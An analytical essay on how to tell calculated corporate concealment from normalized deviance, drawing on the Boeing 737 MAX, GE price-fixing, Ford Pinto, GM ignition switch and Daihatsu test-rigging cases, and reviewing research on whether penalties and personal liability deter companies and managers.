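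People who knew the facts concealed them through silence and delay. This fits deterrence theory better than the MCAS episode does, since repairing the alert early would have cost money and Boeing had little reason to fear the FAA. When the committee reported three years later, the FAA had still not penalized the company for it. But the records do not show that anyone estimated the likely penalty, and the employees may simply have thought the alert was unimportant.

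### Did money drive these decisions?

The committee's report can be criticized for overstating financial pressure. Every aircraft manufacturer has rivals and deadlines, and these pressures do not cause most aircraft to crash. The Southwest discount was about 1% of the aircraft's list price, which was more than $100 million. Keeping two versions of an aircraft similar also has a legitimate purpose, because pilots who fly both are less likely to confuse them. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended removing MCAS from the manuals on similar grounds, saying the company did not want to give pilots more information than was useful.

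The criticism is strongest for the design of MCAS. The employees who dismissed the danger of repeated activation told each other that it was not a safety issue, and the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds matched FAA guidance. Boeing's employees could have made the same mistakes on a project with no deadline. Money is a much better explanation for Boeing's wish to keep attention off MCAS than for the design, since the reasons in the 2013 records are cost and training. Those records also undermine Muilenburg's explanation that Boeing was sparing pilots unnecessary detail, because they contain nothing about it.

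The size of the discount matters less than it might seem, because employees had been told that Level B was a requirement and worked towards it without needing to know what Southwest's contract was worth.

### Warnings from the Renton factory

Boeing assembles the 737 in Renton, near Seattle. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, emailed the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, to say that schedule pressure was damaging quality and safety. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

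Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop production if it had such problems, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production and rehired retired employees to keep the lines moving. The account of Campbell's reply depends on Pierson's testimony, but the email shows that a manager had received the warning in writing.

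Employees working on Boeing's MAX simulators had made similar complaints that spring. One wrote in April 2018 that the schedule "simply did not permit" any corrections and that he had objected to the plan from the beginning. Boeing later said that the messages dated from early in the simulators' service and that all the simulators now worked properly.

The Lion Air crash, three months after Pierson's meeting, does not confirm what he said about the factory, because the sensor that gave MCAS false readings was a refurbished part that a mechanic had installed the day before. The January 2024 blowout is more relevant to his warning because that fault began at Renton.

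### A door plug without bolts

A door plug is a panel that fills an exit an airline does not need. On 5 January 2024, one came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing before the flight. Even one of them could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

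The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the fault to September 2023. Workers at Renton opened the plug to repair some rivets and did not create the required record. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists who were supposed to do so were at work. Without a record, no inspector knew to check the plug. The investigators never found out who closed it.

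Because the record was missing, Boeing's inspectors, the airline and the FAA did not know about the fault, but there is no evidence that anyone wanted to hide it. A worker may have skipped the paperwork to save time, or may not have known that the job required any. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA had failed to make the company correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with its parts removal process. The NTSB's summary of its findings does not mention schedule pressure.

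Boeing surveyed about 2,100 of its workers in May 2024, four months after the blowout, while the FAA was watching the company closely. Democratic staff on a Senate subcommittee made the results public. Gulf News reports that fewer than half of frontline manufacturing workers said schedule pressure had not caused their team to lower its standards. The rest did not necessarily say that it had, since some may have been unsure. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up.

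An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported to the FAA in February 2024. It began work before the blowout and did not investigate it. After more than 250 interviews, the panel described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety, and found that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganized the management of its authorized representatives, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

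The FAA says it has "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing since the blowout (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The NTSB nevertheless urged the agency to assess Boeing's safety culture.

### Pressure after the criminal settlement

The survey and the blowout both came after Boeing had paid a criminal penalty. In January 2021 it settled a charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS. Under the three-year agreement, it paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation, and promised to improve its compliance programme. The blowout happened two days before the agreement was due to expire. Prosecutors said in 2024 that Boeing had broken its promise, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 after prosecutors and the company reached a new agreement.

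The settlement evidently did not end schedule pressure in the factory. One reason may be that the $243.6 million fine only took back what the government calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. But the crashes and the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more, about $20 billion by common estimates, and workers still reported pressure. A supervisor with aircraft to finish by Friday bears none of these losses personally.

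Whether the penalty did any good is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much pressure the factory would have been under without it. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers because of the pandemic and needed to deliver aircraft to recover its losses, which could have cancelled out an improvement. The 2016 and 2024 surveys can't settle the question, because different groups of employees answered different questions. The charge also concerned deceiving a regulator about pilot training, and a company could become more honest with the FAA without slowing its production line.

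To measure the settlement's effect, researchers would need answers to the same questions from the same factory before and after 2021, and from a similar manufacturer that had not paid a penalty. Without those answers, the persistence of pressure shows that the settlement was not enough to end it, but penalties on a company may still have some effect.

### Two pilots or their managers?

In the 2021 settlement, prosecutors blamed the deception on two of Boeing's technical pilots and agreed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. They later charged one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud.

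On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers had approved the stronger version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the change, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did. That November, after a simulator session, he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the document listing the differences between the two versions of the 737.

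Prosecutors argued that by then he knew MCAS could operate at low speeds and was hiding it. His lawyers said he had been describing a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury decided only that there was reasonable doubt about his guilt, not who else was responsible.

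The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had put the blame higher up. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), its chair, Peter DeFazio, said that Boeing had been under pressure to "deliver profits for Wall Street" and that the company and the FAA had gambled with public safety. Rick Larsen, who led the aviation subcommittee, blamed senior managers' priorities, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

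The committee thought Forkner was acting on an implied message from his managers. After the FAA accepted Level B, he talked at least one airline out of simulator training and boasted, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." Boeing had given his team an award for helping to develop the Level B training. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known he was pressuring airlines, and he did not report to either of them.

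Two technical pilots could not have done all this by themselves, since they did not sign the contract with Southwest, reject the airspeed indicator or decide to deliver aircraft with a broken alert. The committee's account explains these decisions better than blaming the two pilots does, but it does not show that senior managers chose to deceive the FAA. The committee found it "difficult to know" whether Boeing's silence towards pilots was deliberate deception or poor judgement. Managers set a goal that discouraged openness, and employees could pursue it without being ordered to hide anything.

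Forkner is the only Boeing employee prosecutors have charged over the MAX. Managers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the person who wrote the most damaging messages is more likely to face trial than the people who set the target.

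## How can calculated concealment be told from concealment that nobody planned?

A congressional committee had about 600,000 pages of Boeing's records and still could not tell whether the company's silence towards pilots was deception or poor judgement. Most investigators have far less evidence, and the people they interview have good reason to describe a choice as an accident. People can revise their later explanations more easily than what they did at the time, so the most useful tests are based on conduct.

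### Five tests

| Test | Firm-level calculation | Manager-level calculation | Normalized deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did participants know they were breaking a rule? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did they hide it from their own superiors? | No, only from outsiders | Yes | No, they recorded it openly |
| Who gained? | The company | The manager, sometimes at the company's expense | Nobody in particular |
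| What happened after a warning? | It stopped, or people hid it better | The same, once the manager himself was at risk | It went on, and people explained the warning away |
| Did it return under new people? | Yes, while it still paid | Only if pay and targets stayed the same | Yes, because newcomers inherited the precedents |

Hiding is the most informative sign of calculated concealment, because it takes effort and makes sense only if somebody expects an objection. But structural secrecy can look like hiding. A board may never have heard about a fault because five people each shortened a report in good faith.

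If participants knew the rule, their conduct was not normalized deviance in the strict sense. They still may not have weighed the penalty, since people with a ready excuse for breaking a rule may never think about the penalty. Denying knowledge of the rule is weak evidence of ignorance, because almost anyone facing punishment will do it.

Gain discriminates least of all. Nearly all concealment saves a company money for a while, including the kind nobody planned.

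How much a response to a warning reveals about intent depends on the warning, because a colleague's doubts are easier to explain away than a subpoena. People who have already broken the law may also keep lying to avoid certain punishment, as at Volkswagen in 2014, so persistence does not prove that they saw nothing wrong. Repeated concealment suggests that the problem goes beyond a few bad managers, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps finding concealment profitable or its staff no longer notice that they are concealing anything.

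### Price-fixing as the normal way to do business

In February 1961 a federal judge in Philadelphia sentenced 29 makers of heavy electrical equipment, led by General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse, and many of their executives. They had fixed prices and rigged bids on equipment worth about $7 billion, according to *Corporations*, Time's report on the sentencing. Executives met in hotels and resorts to divide up the market, and in one scheme they took turns submitting the low bid. Geis notes in *White Collar Crime* that several defendants were deacons or vestrymen of their churches and one was president of his local chamber of commerce.

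The conspirators knew they were breaking the law. F. F. Loock, president of the Allen-Bradley company, said that nobody at the meetings "was so stupid he didn't know" this, and added that it was the only way to run a business. Time reported that a GE marketing manager told a Senate subcommittee he "went to great lengths" to conceal what he was doing and had not expected to get caught. According to Brooks (1969), who read all 1,459 pages of the hearings, the conspirators allegedly used code numbers and public telephones and doctored their expense accounts.

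The executives had come to see price-fixing as ordinary, but they doctored expense accounts to cover it up because they still saw it as a crime. Vaughan's account of normalized deviance therefore does not fit. Both the firms and the managers stood to gain. The judge, J. Cullen Ganey, spoke of promotion, security and large salaries, and many executives complained that they had to go along to keep their jobs.

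According to Time's *Government*, two former GE managers testified to the Senate that they had argued against the meetings, telling a superior that competitors used them to commit GE to its list prices and then undercut it. By this account, the dispute was over whether price-fixing worked. Nobody seems to have raised the likely penalty, perhaps because everyone thought it remote.

According to a working paper from the FTC, a US competition authority, the collusive meetings ended in July 1959, the month the Justice Department announced a grand jury investigation. The risk of prosecution was no longer remote, and the available evidence indicates that the meetings did not resume. GE's written ban on collusion had not stopped them.

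The deterrence condition predicts this when *p* jumps. The companies' fines came to $1,787,000, or about 0.03% of the $7 billion in sales, but later damage suits by customers cut the manufacturers' after-tax income by more than $150 million. It is less clear whether the conduct returned in another form. In *United States v. General Electric Co* (1977), the U.S. District Court in Philadelphia entered a settlement with GE in a case about exchanging price information, which competitors can do without meeting.

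### The Pinto memo and the man who voted against a recall

In 1977, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of selling a small car for seven years in which it knew hundreds of people would needlessly burn to death. The fuel tank of the Pinto could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The best-known evidence was a memo that compared the cost of safer fuel systems with the value of the lives they would save:

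- **Cost:** 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = about $137 million
- **Benefit:** (180 deaths × $200,000) + (180 burn injuries × $67,000) + (2,100 burned cars × $700) = $49.5 million

On these figures the change was not worth making. The memo is poor evidence about the Pinto, although no other document has done more to persuade people that companies are amoral calculators. Ford's analysts were estimating fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and they counted cars and light trucks from every manufacturer. They took the values for deaths and injuries from figures that the US road safety regulator had calculated in 1972, two years after the Pinto went on sale, so the memo cannot record the decision to sell it. Ford had prepared it for the regulator to argue against a proposed rule.

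There is better evidence of a choice in the Pinto's development. *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013), an essay first published in 1992, describes how Ford developed the car in about 25 months, against an industry average of 43, and insisted that it cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. Ford was already tooling the factory when crash tests showed the fault. Eight of the 11 cars tested had potentially catastrophic tank ruptures, and the other three had all been modified to protect the tank. One of the modifications would have cost $11 a car, but Ford did not adopt it. Ford broke no federal standard, because the relevant one came into force only in 1976.

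Dennis Gioia became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973, with about 100 recall campaigns to oversee. He received a few reports of Pintos that had burned after low-speed collisions. He had learned to look for frequent failures or a directly traceable cause, and these reports showed neither. Seeing a burned-out car upset him enough that he brought the case to his department. Everyone there, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall, but none of them knew about the crash tests at the time.

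The second vote is harder to explain. By then people inside Ford knew about the crash tests, so the department compared the Pinto with other small cars and found it "merely the worst of a bad lot". Gioia again voted against a recall. Like NASA's engineers, the group had judged a danger by comparing it with what was already in use. Gioia says he saw no ethical issue at the time. He attributes this to mental "scripts", routines for sorting familiar cases that let people act without thinking each one through.

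His account is retrospective and, as he concedes, may look self-serving. But he also owned a Pinto throughout and sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had thought it a firetrap. Private conduct like this is a useful extra test of what people believed, because they weren't responding to questions. Ed Pierson's reluctance to put his family on a Boeing aircraft, by contrast, suggests that he doubted its safety.

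*Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) goes further than Gioia. Drawing on original documents and interviews, it argues that nobody ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the car was a routine outcome of separate departments doing their work. This is persuasive about the company as a whole, because no single department had to choose between profit and lives. It is less persuasive about the $11 part, because some person or committee turned it down and could have accepted it.

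Gioia mentions a detail that complicates his own explanation. Ford's legal office forbade staff to use the word "problem" in public, even in service bulletins, because it implied that the company was at fault, so they had to write "condition" instead. Gioia may never have thought about liability, but a lawyer had, and had made a rule that Gioia followed as routine. A group can innocently follow a rule that someone else designed with a penalty in mind.

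### An ignition switch that nobody classed as dangerous

General Motors (GM) began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and similar cars in February 2014 because their ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. GM hired a law firm to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade, and the firm's chairman, Anton Valukas, reported to GM's board that May.

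Valukas traced much of the delay to GM's engineers classifying stalling in the Cobalt as a customer convenience issue rather than a safety issue. They knew before the car went on sale that it could stall, but they did not realize that turning the key also switched off the airbags. In 2005 they considered several repairs and rejected them, partly because none made an acceptable business case. That would have been a normal way to handle a convenience issue, which is what the engineers thought they had.

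The evidence about what people knew in the early years therefore favours normalized deviance or plain error. The evidence about hiding is mixed. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing its part number. For years this misled colleagues trying to work out why older Cobalts had a fault that newer ones lacked. He told Valukas that he did not remember approving the change. Employees drafting a bulletin for dealers avoided the word "stall" because it might suggest a safety problem, much as Ford's staff had avoided "problem" thirty years before.

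GM also had a copy of a 2007 crash report in which a Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch to the airbags, but nobody there acted on it. Valukas described meetings where everyone nodded in agreement to a plan that nobody then carried out, and a "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed outward to show that someone else was responsible. Mary Barra, the chief executive, said he had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts. His firm had worked for GM for years, and GM had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although he was critical of the company.

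### Daihatsu's tests

Staff at Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, cheated on safety tests for more than thirty years. The company admitted rigging side-impact tests in April 2023, after an insider reported it, and appointed an independent committee. In December 2023 the committee reported 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, and the number had grown after 2014.

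In 143 instances, staff put false information in a document for the authorities. In another 28 they improperly altered or adjusted what they were testing, and in three they manipulated the original data. For some crash tests, they set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensor.

The testers must have known they were departing from the procedure, since nobody uses a timer by mistake. But no tester stood to profit much from it, and the committee found no evidence that senior managers had ordered the cheating or known about it. It blamed very tight development schedules. Certification came at the end, when the company had already fixed the launch date, and staff felt they had to pass every test the first time. Managers left the work to them and did not check it.

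Daihatsu's cheating continued for three decades, during which most of the people involved must have changed. That fits Ashforth and Anand's theory, in which newcomers learn a corrupt practice as part of the job, better than it fits any column in the table. A larger fine on the company would have meant little to a tester who already feared missing the launch date more than getting caught.

The committee said that Daihatsu's executives deserved blame before the employees who had falsified the tests. It evidently did not think the executives' ignorance excused them.

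### Choosing not to know

Leaders can arrange to be ignorant. Suppose the head of the boiler maker allows six months for work that his engineers say needs twelve. He asks for a one-page progress report, does not ask how they met the deadline, and dismisses two of them when the leaking valve is discovered. An investigator who applied the five tests to him would find that he knew of no violation and hid nothing. He would have got his launch, and he could sincerely call what happened a failure of culture, an explanation that is very convenient for him because it implies that nobody decided anything.

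This is the most serious objection to explaining concealment by routine, and the price-fixing case supports it. GE said that its convicted managers were "nonconformists" who had defied its written policy. But George Burens, one of those managers, testified that when he took over a division in 1951, his superior Henry Van Erben told him that the only way to run the business was to set prices with competitors. Burens said that when he asked about the policy, Van Erben replied that he had promised GE's head, Ralph Cordiner, that Cordiner "would never hear about it" unless he told Van Erben to stop.

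If that is true, Cordiner was offered the chance not to know and took it by saying nothing. It may not be true, because Burens was repeating what one man said he had told another, GE had fired Burens, and Cordiner denied it. Testimony was also inconclusive in a second dispute from the same hearings. Four GE men swore that vice president Arthur Vinson had approved the meetings at a lunch in Philadelphia, and all four passed lie-detector tests, which are not reliable. Vinson produced restaurant bills and appointment records to show that he had been elsewhere, and prosecutors dropped the charge against him. Judge Ganey thought it "naive" to believe that top officials had not known, but the government never had enough evidence to charge them.

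Cordiner, for his part, rejected the phrase "corporate disgrace" and pointed out that GE alone had fired its convicted employees, as Time reported.

A sixth test that may help is what leaders did when they had a chance to find out. An investigator can ask whether anyone senior wondered how staff had met a target that the staff themselves had called impossible, or whether an audit stopped just after it turned up something awkward. Some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want any. He found no instruction against taking notes. When employees believe this without being told, the company has probably given them reason to.

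Suspicion can go too far. Vaughan quotes Harold Wilensky's complaint that critics of organizations see "diabolical plots where there is only drift". Senior managers are busy, and most of what they fail to ask about is harmless.

### What the law says about wilful blindness

American courts treat some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In United States v. Jewell (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with marijuana in a hidden compartment. He knew about the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance was as blameworthy as knowledge.

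The modern test for wilful blindness comes from Global-Tech. It requires that a person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked an American lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its product was a copy. The Supreme Court held that this was wilful blindness. Although it was a patent case, the justices took the doctrine from criminal law.

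Both parts of the test are difficult to prove against the head of a large company. A prosecutor has to show that the executive personally thought a violation highly probable, not just that he should have. The prosecutor must also show that he acted to avoid finding out, and setting a harsh deadline or not asking a question will rarely count. An executive who cancels an audit after hearing a rumour is at greater legal risk than one who never ordered audits. The doctrine therefore mostly misses people who organized their work so that signs of a violation would never reach them.

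In 1987 an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, even if no one employee had put the facts together. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way. Where courts do combine it, structural secrecy is no defence for the firm, though it may still protect its leaders.

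### The cases nobody hears about

The closest figure for how often each account is right comes from Grabosky, who, Vaughan reports, found careful weighing in two of 17 cases from public bodies. The 17 cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. Some of the other 15 cases may also have involved weighing that was quick or unrecorded, since officials who weigh up a crime have good reason not to write it down.

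A larger problem is that researchers can study only concealment that somebody detected. Suppose 100 companies hide a fault, 50 by calculation and 50 without planning to. If the companies that planned it hide their faults better, the authorities might catch 10% of them and 40% of the others. Researchers would then see five calculated cases and 20 unplanned ones, and conclude that 80% of corporate concealment is unplanned, when the true figure is 50%.

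The known cases could also be biased toward calculated schemes, because these need accomplices, who can talk, and can leave suspicious patterns. Price-fixing, for example, left the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, with a series of almost identical bids. A group that drifts into concealment has no secret plan for a member to reveal. Nobody will look at its files unless its product fails, and the Pinto and the Cobalt came to attention because people died in them.

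Collections of corporate scandals leave out the companies that penalties have deterred. A board that weighs the penalties for hiding a fault and decides to report it is reasoning as an amoral calculator would, but no scandal follows and nobody writes a case study. These collections therefore make deterrence look weaker than it is.

### When one account turns into another

The tests give conflicting results partly because investigators apply them to a whole affair, which may have lasted decades. The government said the electrical conspiracy had gone on for nearly 25 years. Somebody must have chosen to start it, but by 1951 a new division head could learn about it in a briefing on how the business worked. After four Ohio businessmen went to jail in another antitrust case in October 1959, some of the executives under investigation began weighing penalties again and agreed to testify in return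 for immunity.

Ford's handling of the Pinto began as unplanned drift and became more deliberate. Gioia, who left Ford in 1975, notes that most of the conduct critics call unethical came after he left, when Ford stonewalled even though the car was clearly defective. The company recalled the 1971–76 models only in 1978, after the regulator found them defective.

GM's case changed in the same way, at a fairly precise date. In a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, the company paid $900 million and admitted that from about the spring of 2012 some of its employees knew the switch could stop the airbags from working. The law required carmakers to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but GM took until February 2014. No fine could have made the engineers of 2005 report a danger they had classified as an inconvenience. But the employees who knew of the danger in 2012 might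 have got the cars recalled almost two years sooner if they had faced personal penalties.

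## Which penalties and controls change conduct inside companies?

GM's case suggests that a penalty can matter once somebody knows there is something to report. Researchers study how often penalties work by comparing companies that face different levels of enforcement, or by following companies before and after a penalty.

### What the pooled studies found

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 106 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They averaged the results separately for laws, punishments, regulatory policy (such as inspections and an agency's resources) and combinations of these. Most of the averages come from studies that compared companies or people at a single point in time. The table shows the averages based on correlations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means less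 offending where enforcement was stronger.

| Intervention | Offending by companies | Offending by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Regulatory policy | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) |
| Several types combined | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.19) |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means differences in enforcement account for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Laws on their own had an even smaller effect on companies, which was borderline statistically significant. Of 25 averages, 16 were in the direction of deterrence, but only four of those were significant.

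Of the four, regulatory policy had the one large effect, substantially reducing offending in eight comparisons between groups of companies. However, the 18 correlations behind the figure in the table linked it to slightly more offending. Simpson and colleagues suggest that regulation may provoke defiance beyond a certain point, but they call this conjecture.

CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, part of the US Justice Department's guide to crime policies, rates deterrence strategies "Ineffective" on the basis of this review. That rating is too harsh, because it uses three company-level averages and leaves out the combined interventions and the large effect of regulatory policy. The result for punishing companies is also inconclusive rather than negative, since its confidence interval includes effects larger than the average for combined interventions.

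*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Laws and punishments on their own had little or no effect. Regulatory policy reduced offending by companies, but not in every type of study. Only combined interventions had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. The paper recommends a mixture of measures, including consistent inspections with some cooperation or teaching. In the earlier 2014 figures, however, the intervals for punishment and for combined interventions overlap almost completely, so those figures don't show that a mixture works better than punishment alone.

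Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, finds the conclusions credible within the "considerable limitations" of the data, but notes that they leave open which mixture to use and how to combine punishment with persuasion. He also wants researchers to measure injuries and environmental damage as well as offences, because most of these laws exist to prevent harm.

The researchers later became more cautious. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* that averaging results is a problem when the studies define corporate crime differently.

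Both analyses are hard to apply to concealment. Only 0.6% of the effect sizes in the 2014 review concerned consumer safety, while nearly half concerned the environment. The review also left out offences with mainly personal motives, which would exclude some cases where managers hide a fault at their employer's expense. Better-designed studies tended to find weaker effects, and so did studies that used official records instead of people's own reports.

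Officials can record only the violations they discover. If stricter enforcement uncovers more of them, it may seem to have failed even if companies are offending less. If companies respond to a penalty by hiding violations better, recorded violations will fall and the penalty may seem to have worked.

### What managers say they would do

Vignette studies ask people how they would act in an invented situation instead of relying on official records. Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson (1996) used this method to study four corporate offences, including price-fixing and bribery. The threat of formal or informal sanctions made people less willing to offend, but mainly when their moral objections were weak. People with strong objections hardly considered what they might gain or lose by offending.

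Vaughan objects that researchers in these studies tell respondents that the act is a violation and spell out the possible gains and penalties. This information is seldom so clear when people make decisions at work. Respondents also answer outside the company's culture and without their own jobs at stake. She adds that when such studies find little deterrence, researchers question the study's design rather than the assumption that people weigh gains against penalties.

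Her complaint limits what vignettes can test but does not make them useless. Volkswagen's supervisors and GE's price-fixers knew they were breaking the law, so a vignette could describe their position fairly realistically. It could not do the same for an engineer who saw no violation, because the question would reveal it.

Simpson (1992), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies*, interviewed managers and found that they generally did not think about deterrence when making ethical choices. When they did consider legal penalties, they thought of crimes such as embezzlement and employee theft, not offences committed for the company.

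If the main obstacle to deterrence is that managers don't bear the company's losses, managers who own the business should respond to penalties more than those who don't. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found no significant difference between owners and non-owners among the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes. Heads who said they thought more about sanctions were no easier to deter. But many of the heads were nurses with a strong sense of professional duty, so the result may not hold for executives at a carmaker.

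*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* offers more support for the deterrence condition. In the study, environmental managers at American businesses chose between hypothetical scenarios. They were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and to its likelihood, as one would expect if they cared about the product *pF*. Their choices also depended on their own experience of penalties and on attitudes to the environment at their workplace.

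### When somebody else pays the fine

A fine can deter other companies only if they hear about it. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 American facilities. They described to each respondent a serious case from the respondent's own industry that the EPA had recently publicized, and only 42% recognized it. Most of those who guessed the fine in that case put it at about a tenth of the actual amount. But 89% of respondents could recall a fine on some other company, 64% a fine on an individual and 31% a prison sentence.

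Of the facilities surveyed, 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they had reviewed their environmental programmes, but about a third had installed new equipment. Respondents who saw a higher risk of being caught and fined were no more likely to have acted. Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a penalty mainly reminds companies to check existing routines. It also reassures companies that obey the law that their competitors are not getting away with breaking it.

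The 63% figure probably overstates the effect, because respondents had just spent an interview discussing penalties and could count any action they had ever taken. Thornton and colleagues estimate that only 10–20% had acted in response to the particular case in their industry.

Still, the reminder is one way a penalty might influence a group that has normalized a departure from its own standards. The boiler maker's engineers do not fear a fine for their own valve, but they might re-examine it if a competitor were fined for the same kind of leak.

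Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers at electroplating and chemical plants for *Motivating Management*. They found that years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single penalty, whether on the plant itself or on another company. Small and medium-sized firms worried about deterrence much more than large ones, which suggests that fines may have less influence on a company the size of Boeing.

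Pollution records provide stronger evidence for deterrence than the interviews do. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, although the average fine was only $48,000. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra fine reduced violations much more than an extra inspection did.

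In an average month, just over 2% of the mills were in violation. A state with 20 mills could therefore expect about five violations a year, and one fine would prevent about three of them.

Mills may have paid more attention to each other's fines than the facilities in Thornton's study did because the mills were large and shared a regulator. Shimshack and Ward think a fine showed every mill in the state that the regulator was willing to punish. But their estimate depends on only 24 fines, imposed by eight authorities.

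The finding also depends on the mills' own reports, which a fine could have led them to falsify. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported different results when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. They acknowledge that this check could miss a mill that cut its pollution just for the visit, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions during tests, because inspectors discussed their plans with the mill's managers beforehand.

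The mills had good reason to be honest, because an employee who deliberately falsified a report risked prison, while a mill that admitted a violation usually faced only a modest fine, if any.

The EPA concludes in a white paper that the literature strongly supports the view that penalties deter violations, both at the plants penalized and at others. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence from the mills supports it. Fines deter violations where a company has to measure a known quantity every month and compare it with a fixed limit, because a mill manager can hardly miss a reading over the limit. It is harder to deter companies from hiding product faults, because somebody first has to decide that a fault exists.

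### Making the manager pay

Personal liability is meant to deter managers by raising what they themselves could lose. In United States v. Park (1975), the US Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over a rodent-infested warehouse. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to do so. Park was fined only $250, but this kind of liability can reach executives who arrange not to know about violations, whom the wilful blindness test mostly misses.

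Since 2016, large British banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each main area of their business. Regulators can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This raises *b*, the chance of blame in the manager's version of the deterrence condition, because the bank has recorded who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

There is little evidence on whether personal liability works. Raghunandan found that wage theft was more common after executives' liability had decreased, which is some evidence that liability deters. However, Vaughan cites research by David Weisburd and colleagues, who followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found that prison had not deterred them from reoffending. That finding leaves the question open, because personal liability is mainly meant to deter people who have not yet offended. The 2014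 Campbell review found tentative evidence that punishing companies may reduce financial crime more than punishing individuals does, but only a few studies allowed the comparison.

Personal liability is known to fail through scapegoating. A company under investigation often controls the records that show who decided what, and senior managers can blame a subordinate. Lawyers for Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot, called him a scapegoat. Naming the responsible managers in advance makes this harder, but a bank could still name someone who has the title but too little power.

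Pay recovery also targets managers, particularly those who leave before anyone discovers the problem. Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover bonuses from current and former top executives when the company corrects accounts that had inflated the bonuses, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule would not have applied to the boiler maker's head of quality, because it covers accounts, not test results, and probably does not cover managers of his rank.

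Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies that had adopted pay recovery voluntarily, before the rule existed, later corrected their accounts less often. This could mean either that the accounts were more accurate or that executives had become less willing to admit errors. In a second study (2015), Chan and colleagues found that managers turned to other ways of reaching profit targets, such as cutting research spending, which is usually legal and harder to detect than a false figure.

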